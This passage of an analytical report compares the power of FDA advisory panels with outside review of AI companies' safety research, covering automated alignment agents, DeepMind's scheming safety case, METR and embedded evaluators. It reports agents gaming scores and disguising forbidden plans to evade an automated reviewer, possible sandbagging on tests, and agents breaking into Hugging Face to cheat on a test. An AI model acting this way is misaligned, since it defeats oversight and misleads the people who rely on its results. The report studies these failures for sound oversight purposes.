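Under a comply-or-explain duty, FDA would have to follow a panel's advice or publish its reasons for rejecting it. Daval and Kesselheim propose such a duty, modelled on the Clean Air Act. That law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consult a committee of outside scientists when it reviews national air quality standards, and to explain in its proposed rule where and why it departs from their recommendations. Under their proposal, FDA panel members could submit written comments, including dissents, before the agency decided on a drug, and the agency would reply to them in its decision.

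The duty would have to be in a statute. Under Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) guidance, a director who disagrees with the agency's vaccine advisers should send them a memo, let them respond, and then publish a notice for 30 days of public comment. Daval and Kesselheim could find no such notice for the director's 2021 decision to overrule the advisers on COVID-19 boosters.

A statute already requires FDA to explain why it approved a new drug without sending it to a panel, but the explanation can be uninformative. When FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, it wrote only that the drug "did not raise new or unexpected safety or efficacy issues" for its class, although doctors were arguing about both.

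FDA published a short response to some of the points raised at the aducanumab meeting, so a duty to explain would probably not have stopped that approval by itself. Daval and Kesselheim know of no study of how often EPA departs from its advisers, and there is little evidence on whether the duty changes decisions. The duty would probably most deter officials who know their reasons would look weak in writing.

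The duty could also make FDA describe considerations other than the trial data. AJMC reports that Sean Tunis, who has worked at both FDA and Medicare, told a conference that people wrongly treat the evidence as the whole decision. He thinks FDA approved aducanumab partly because patients had gone so long without a new drug, and he wants agencies to set out every factor they weighed.

### A second meeting and better questions

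FDA told the aducanumab panel that it was not using plaque removal as a surrogate for benefit, then approved the drug on the basis of that surrogate. If the law had required a second meeting whenever the grounds for approval changed, the panel could have examined the new argument. Daval and Kesselheim suggest a broader rule, in which Congress would require FDA to consult a panel before certain decisions, such as accelerated approvals.

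The main objection is delay, which matters a great deal to people with a fatal disease. A rule that applied only when FDA changed the legal grounds would probably cause few extra meetings, but one triggered by any new analysis would cause many more. Biogen, for instance, sent FDA further analyses after the November vote, and the panel's members had not seen them, according to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*.

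The trigger must also leave the agency little room for interpretation. The charter of Medicare's evidence panel called for meetings when evidence was "controversial or complex". Tunis said the panel used to meet four to six times a year but has met only once or twice a year since 2012. Medicare did not convene it for its decision on the Alzheimer's antibodies, which he considered the agency's most controversial in at least ten years.

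Panels could also write their own questions, which would stop FDA from wording them in a drug's favour, as it did with aducanumab. But a panel might ask something that doesn't match the legal test FDA must apply, and Tunis warned that good questions are harder to write than people realise.

Daval and Kesselheim prefer that panels vote on standard questions. Every panel considering an ordinary approval would vote on whether there is substantial evidence that the drug is safe and effective for the proposed use. For accelerated approval, members would vote on whether the surrogate endpoint is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. FDA could still add its own questions. When the aducanumab panel met in November 2020, FDA was considering ordinary approval, so the panel would have needed a second meeting to vote on the surrogate.

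Members would also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, as Medicare's panel does. Tunis recalled that experts would tell Medicare their doubts in private, but almost none would state them at a public microphone. Ratings eased the pressure because the panel was assessing the evidence, not making a decision. But an agency can ignore an average rating of 3 much more easily than a vote of 10 to 0, so ratings work better alongside votes than in place of them.

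### A veto on approval

Many panel members want more power. In August 2021, two months after FDA approved aducanumab, *Power To The (Adcomm) People* (Gingery) reported a survey of people who had served on FDA panels in the previous five years. It found that 63% wanted a threshold for votes, and many thought an overwhelmingly negative vote should prevent approval. The respondents were asked about their own influence soon after FDA had overridden their colleagues, so experts in general may be less enthusiastic.

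Critics answer that a panel judges the evidence, while FDA must decide how to act on it. Paul Maruff, an Alzheimer's researcher at a consultancy that works with Biogen, argued in The Medical Republic's *Evidence for Alzheimer’s drug doesn’t cut it* that regulators decide "within the context of societal demands and needs". He pointed out that FDA has approved cancer drugs with modest benefits for patients who had no alternative. This is a good argument against letting a panel veto drugs with a small but real benefit, but it is less persuasive when the panel doubts that a drug has any benefit.

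Some people would abolish votes rather than make them binding, because votes "box you in", as Tunis put it. But the Federation of American Scientists cites a survey of more than 400 panel members, 95% of whom wanted to keep votes on benefits and risks.

A veto would also give FDA a new reason to avoid panels. The agency could ask a panel about one trial instead of whether to approve the drug, as it did with aducanumab, or hold no meeting. A veto would therefore work only if FDA had to hold meetings and ask standard questions.

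A fully binding vote would also require FDA to approve any drug the panel supported, even if FDA's own reviewers had found a safety problem. Neither Daval and Kesselheim nor the Federation of American Scientists proposes this.

### An illustrative example

Nobody knows how often FDA and its panels are right, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose FDA receives 100 applications, for 60 drugs that work and 40 that don't. The agency and the panel each judge 80% of each kind correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both are right about 64 drugs and both are wrong about 4. They disagree about the other 32, and each is right about 16 of those.

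If either the FDA or the panel can refuse a drug, a useless drug is approved only when both misjudge it, so 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6 useless drugs are approved. But a drug that works must convince both, so 60 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 38.4 of the 60 that work are approved and 21.6 are not.

To include the effect of advice, suppose the agency reconsiders whenever the panel disagrees. It corrects itself in 8 of the 16 disagreements where the panel is right, and gives way in 2 of the 16 where the panel is wrong. It then makes 14 mistakes instead of 20: the 4 that the panel also makes, the 8 it fails to correct, and the 2 it makes by giving way.

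Now suppose the agency and the panel both rely on the same misleading briefing document. Each is still wrong about 20 drugs, but 12 of those drugs are the same, so the panel can correct the agency on only 8. If the agency responds to disagreement at the same rates as before, it makes 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 mistakes after advice.

| Rule | Wrong approvals, independent mistakes | Wrong refusals, independent mistakes | Wrong approvals, shared mistakes | Wrong refusals, shared mistakes |
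|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Agency after advice | 5.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| Either may refuse | 1.6 | 21.6 | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| Panel binds | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

Advice produces the fewest mistakes in total, but the veto produces the fewest wrong approvals. If mistakes are independent, moving from advice to a veto prevents 4 wrong approvals and adds 13.2 wrong refusals, so the veto is better only if a wrong approval does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That could be true of a risky drug that millions of people might take. It is less likely to be true of a drug for a rare fatal disease, although the sponsor of a wrongly refused drug can run another trial and apply again.

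Compared with the agency alone, the veto prevents 6.4 wrong approvals when the agency and the panel make independent mistakes, but only 3.2 when a shared briefing document leads them to make many of the same ones. If they made all the same mistakes, the four rules would give identical results. When many mistakes are shared, the agency would also seem to follow its panel more closely, because agreement after advice rises from 78% to 89%, even though mistakes rise from 14 to 17.

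FDA could reduce shared mistakes without giving up any authority by always showing panels its reviewers' disagreements. The aducanumab panel's background papers included the statisticians' dissent, which members found convincing, as Alzforum reported.

The case for a veto depends heavily on how well the agency uses the panel's advice. If officials ignore the panel, its advice achieves nothing, and a veto adds only 1.5 wrong refusals for each wrong approval it prevents. Advice also achieves nothing if officials give way to the panel as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

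A fully binding vote replaces the agency's judgement with the panel's. If the panel and the agency make mistakes independently, the panel would have to be right about more than 86% of drugs to do better than the agency does after hearing the panel's advice. That is a lot to expect of part-time advisers, who typically get no more than an hour and a half to ask questions, deliberate and vote, according to Daval and Kesselheim.

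### The European medicines committee

The European Union seems to give its drug advisers much more power. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, part of the European Medicines Agency, adopts a positive or negative opinion on each drug. The European Commission then makes the legally binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Citeline's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*.

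The Commission normally adopts the committee's opinion. But it sent back a negative opinion on renewing the authorisation of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna* calls this a "very rare move". Citeline's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug* describes a case in which the Commission refused a rare-disease drug that the committee had supported.

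However, this committee is closer to FDA's review staff than to an FDA panel. It is responsible for the scientific review, and national governments appoint its members, many of whom work for national drug regulators. Europe's nearest equivalent to an FDA panel is a scientific advisory group, which only advises the committee.

A court judgment on BAILII, a legal database, describes how one such group worked. The committee gave a negative opinion on a cancer drug in December 2017, and the company asked for a re-examination that included outside advice. A group of 11 experts and two patient representatives met on 7 March 2018 and later answered the committee's questions. The committee heard the company on 21 March and confirmed its opinion the next day. The re-examination took five weeks. This suggests that a second panel meeting at FDA need not delay a decision for long.

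### The vaccine advisers

The CDC's vaccine advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, have more direct power. They vote on the exact wording of recommendations, which the CDC's director has rarely overruled. Once the director adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine without charging patients.

In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, citing conflicts of interest, and chose replacements. The new committee weakened the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. Medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, concluded that Kennedy had broken the legal requirement for balanced membership by picking "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees and set aside votes the new committee had taken.

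By early October, the committee had not met since the order and had cancelled two meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government appealed against the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed the block.

The lawsuit limited Kennedy's control of the committee but left the CDC without a working one. If FDA needed a panel's consent to approve a drug, a similar dispute could stop all approvals. If FDA could approve a drug unless a panel voted against it, officials could avoid a veto by not holding meetings.

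### The preventive-services task force and the Constitution

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteers, grades services such as cancer screening. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. The grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act made A and B grades binding by requiring most insurers to cover those services free of charge. More than 150 million people rely on this rule, according to a *Los Angeles Times* opinion article, *Pink ribbons won't keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026).

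Braidwood Management and several other employers and individuals challenged the rule. The US Constitution requires the Senate to confirm "principal officers", who include heads of departments. Congress can let a department head appoint "inferior officers", but someone the Senate has confirmed must supervise them. Braidwood argued that task force members had no such supervisor. A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that the members could not be free from political pressure while a political appointee directed them.

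In June 2025, the task force won *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* in the US Supreme Court by six votes to three. Its binding grades survived because the health secretary had so much control over them. The majority held that the secretary can dismiss members at will. The secretary can also block a recommendation during the year or more before insurers must follow it. Congress had called the task force "independent", but the majority interpreted this mainly as independence from members' universities, hospitals and professional associations.

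The case therefore limits how strong Congress could make an FDA panel. A veto that the secretary could reverse would probably be constitutional but not final. If nobody could reverse it, members might need Senate confirmation, which is impractical for people who advise FDA a few days a year. Congress might have some room between these extremes. The majority did not object that the secretary cannot force the task force to award an A or B, and a panel that withheld its consent to a drug would be doing something similar, although the secretary could still replace its members and ask again. A duty to explain, a second meeting and standard questions avoid the problem because FDA keeps the final decision.

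### Does binding power make a panel worth capturing?

The task force's recent history supports the claim that people try to control panels with binding power. The lawsuit put a more political official in charge of appointments. The director of a research agency chose the members until June 2023, when the health secretary took over while the case was pending. KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* reports that after the ruling, Kennedy cancelled meetings and removed the task force's chair and vice chair. In September 2026, he named half of its members at once.

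*Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force* (Stein, 2026) describes fears that the task force's new specialists, including radiologists and gastroenterologists, will recommend too much screening. The administration had not yet disclosed whether they had conflicts of interest. A member with a stake in a screening company would gain much more from a grade that makes insurers pay for screening than from advice insurers could ignore.

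But binding power can't be the whole explanation. Insurers had to follow both committees' recommendations for well over a decade before any secretary replaced so many members. Kennedy had long campaigned against vaccines, and might have replaced the vaccine advisers even if their advice had not affected insurance. Appointments also matter on purely advisory panels, including the FDA panel that narrowly supported wider use of peptides.

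In Europe, by contrast, the medicines committee has great influence but no single official can replace its members. Companies have gone to court over the committee instead. Investigate Europe reports that PharmaMar, whose cancer drug Aplidin had been refused, alleged a conflict of interest and won a new evaluation. A French company also won a case over the impartiality of two experts who had worked on its drug for alcohol dependence. These cases show that companies care who advises the committee, but not that any company controlled it.

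A binding vote would also make members' financial ties more important. At a conference covered by AJMC, Genevieve Kanter said that the chance of a favourable vote rose from 50% to 85% among members who advised the sponsor or had a financial stake in it. Today FDA can discount a narrow majority that depends on such members, but it could not if the vote were binding.

Binding power therefore probably gives people more reason to try to control a panel, but how easily they can do so depends largely on the rules for appointing and dismissing its members. Congress could protect FDA's panel members from dismissal without good cause, as it has done for the judges who decide patent disputes. But the Supreme Court accepted that protection because a superior could review the judges' decisions. If the Senate did not confirm panel members, Congress could probably give them either this protection or the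 final word on a drug, but not both.

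## Who outside the AI companies reviews their safety research now?

No US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so nobody in the US government reviews AI safety research the way FDA reviews drug trials. Outside review happens mostly because companies agree to it. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving outside evaluators much more access, but the evaluators still only advise. AI systems have also begun to produce some of the research that needs reviewing.

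### What AI agents can already produce

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Much of it consists of finding a bad behaviour, changing the training to reduce it, and checking that the change did no other harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a test of whether AI agents can do this work. Two of the three researchers belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the team built the agents from the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

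The researchers gave the agents ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards), and chose a small, openly available model to repair for each one. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

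The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If training raises a model's honesty rate from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, while one that closes 50% on both scores 50%. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

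For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations. So the agents probably changed how the models behave, and didn't just teach them to pass particular tests.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

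However, this comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the best one would look about 8 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

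The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring system detected, and Opus 4.8 itself made the final judgement on each suspected case, so the agents and their judge may have failed to recognise the same kinds of cheating.

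In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to how a company might use such agents. However, the audit covered only the ten failures, and the agent had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts.

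### Research that only people can judge

Chen's agents could improve quickly because a program could score their work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that some of the most important safety research has no such score. They are most worried about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one.

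Developers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they must rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that human researchers would not, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but a company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

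Evidence from several tests is also difficult to combine, because the tests may share a flaw. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If one shared flaw causes every miss, the chance is still 20%. Copies of the same AI system have the same training, so their errors probably overlap more than those of separate human teams. An FDA panel has a similar problem when it and the agency rely on the same misleading briefing document.

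Bowkis and colleagues support their claim with argument rather than measurement. Nobody knows whether AI-generated safety research contains more unnoticed errors than human research, and unnoticed errors are hard to count. Still, their argument is a good reason not to extend Chen's results to research that no benchmark can score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. One was on controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was on detecting when data have changed too much for a model to handle. Only the first is close to alignment research. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. Members of the original research teams graded the resulting papers as if for a leading conference.

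The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had managed the engineering and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote one of the original papers, called one conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

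The graders co-wrote the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. These biases probably did not change the outcome, because the papers had obvious faults, but two papers are a very small sample.

The study is mildly reassuring about hidden errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data, and AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as human reviewers. However, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, so it is unclear whether it would recognise good work. The human graders had also spent months on the same questions, which few outside reviewers will have done.

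Ordinary peer review is much less thorough. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. He assessed them alone, and with so few papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

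### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The most detailed outside review that did not depend on a company's cooperation concerns a safety case from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need to understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. DeepMind tested both abilities and concluded that the model was not capable enough.

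*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review based almost entirely on published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing each other, and listed their concerns. They then checked the logic of each step, worked out ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

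The reviewers' most basic objection was that DeepMind left important terms vague. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also limited its case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether this covered one laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

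The reviewers also doubted that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing so, but supported this with little more than a short paragraph. The reviewers pointed to the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code in 2012.

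CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both cases weaken DeepMind's assumption by showing that one bad change can sometimes be enough. However, both were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone could get a deliberately harmful change past colleagues.

The reviewers found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the particular skills DeepMind had measured, but only weak evidence that it would lack the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model had deliberately performed badly on the tests.

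Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, a common technique in safety engineering because the people who write a safety case tend to look for support for it. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make one. A research paper might reasonably leave more questions open. DeepMind had no duty to respond or change anything, and the review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card (the public summary of the model's testing).

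### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had more access to company evidence. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including an internal review and the questions from a staff survey.

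Anthropic's case rested mainly on that survey, in which 16 people judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have thought the chance was 40% and still chosen that answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

Five participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from corresponding with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR's May summary (2026), Anthropic had mistakenly counted the missing answer as a no.

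METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. An FDA reviewer might similarly conclude that a drug works but that the sponsor's trial doesn't prove it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and wrote a second version of the review that assumed it had done so. Anthropic had also been expected to revise an earlier sabotage report after METR's (2026) comments. These reviews could improve what the company published, but they came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6.

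As conditions of the access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything from it. But a favourable review would probably have been more convincing if the company could not have suppressed an unfavourable one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR review the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge a redacted report without seeing what was removed.

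### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own safety rules, as well as the finished product.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this change. In it, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that tests just before release come too late to catch problems that arise in development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An evaluator who saw only the final model could not have caught this.

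Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the company's first arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings but can remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly if it thinks a removal is unjustified.

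These terms are a clear improvement on METR's earlier review. Public pressure may have contributed to them, since Reuters had reported days before that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. The terms apply only to METR so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

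Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides how to respond and could end the arrangement.

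OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could work against their developers undetected. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

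OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring corroboration protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder to publish a concern that only one employee knows about.

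Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that limited projects fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. He is right on the published terms, though OpenAI calls this a first phase and could widen the access.

### Laws and the White House accord

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

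The European Union has a more formal system. Under its AI Act, the European Commission appoints a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Commission if they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a serious risk. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Like an FDA panel, the scientific panel only advises, and it advises a regulator rather than the company under review.

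SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. A developer that failed certification could still have released its model, but without that protection.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What becomes public | Can the reviewer stop a model? |
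|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | The reviewers chose themselves | Almost only public documents | The full review | No |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Anthropic | Some unpublished evidence | The review, unless Anthropic vetoes it | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | METR's findings, with limited removals | No |
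| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, data and records | Two reports, with possible removals | No |
| White House accord | The company | Not settled | Not settled | No |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Information that the Commission can demand from companies | Alerts go to the Commission | No, but the Commission can |

In the voluntary arrangements, companies give more access to reviewers they have chosen. The DeepMind reviewers could publish freely, but they could not have discovered something like the missing survey answer, which METR learned about only from Anthropic.

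Companies can also have a way to get outside review and not use it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the trust had not requested one for the August report.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even well-informed evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions. None of the published terms requires Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a model, or even to reply, when an evaluator objects.

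### Money, friends and former colleagues

Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it. Its choice of Accenture, a large consultancy, raises doubts about how strictly it applies them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still endanger a valuable partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

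Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell to OpenAI one day, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

METR's ties to AI companies are mostly personal. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to their employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable relationships might have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job.

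METR criticized the Anthropic survey, so these ties don't prevent it from finding fault, but they could still affect how it judges close calls or which questions it pursues. Anthropic requires the embedded team to keep its work confidential from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, but this protects the company's secrets more than METR's independence.

Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the few people who understand advanced AI models well. FDA has the same difficulty with medical specialists, but federal law requires it to screen panel members and publish its waivers. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which ties are acceptable.

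Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff in private, but this would help only if employees trusted that the conversations would stay private.

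## What would advisory review achieve for AI-generated safety research?

Outside advisers could probably find serious errors in AI-generated safety research, as they already have in research by people, but they would have less influence than FDA's panels over what happens next. After FDA approved aducanumab, hospitals, Medicare and European regulators could each refuse it. When an AI company uses a new model only for its own work, nobody outside the company can refuse it in the same way, so the value of advice depends much more on whether the company wants to hear it.

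### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Most people who compare AI with drugs want a regulator that approves models, not a panel that comments on research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, proposes requiring approval for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other AI products rely on. Developers would have to prove that a model was safe before selling it, and outside auditors would check the proof. The institute also overstates a drug panel's power by describing FDA as sometimes delegating decisions to an advisory committee.

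*Certified Safe* (2024) also supports approval regulation for the most advanced models, but lists groundwork governments should do first. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's AI industry to the snake-oil trade before the 1906 food and drug law.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It attributes the FDA's power to its control of the market, since a company that cannot market a drug to doctors cannot sell it. It also questions whether FDA-style testing suits foundation models, because nobody can list all their uses and harms in advance. This objection is weaker for a single piece of safety research, because reviewers can test a narrow claim such as "this training method stops the model from deceiving users," much as they can test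 a claim that a drug slows one disease.

More recent proposals have come from politicians and the industry. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, or pay daily fines. Turan's (2026) *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for a law letting the government block or reverse a release.

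A month later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body funded by AI companies and run by a mostly independent board. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become compulsory. In October, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that an approval process like FDA's "seems like the very least we should have for AI" (Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

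All these recent proposals focus on a model's public release. A company may rely on AI-generated safety research much earlier, when it decides what to let a new model do internally. Hinton himself worries about AI systems helping to build better ones, according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, and that work can begin long before a release.

### What carries over from the drug panels

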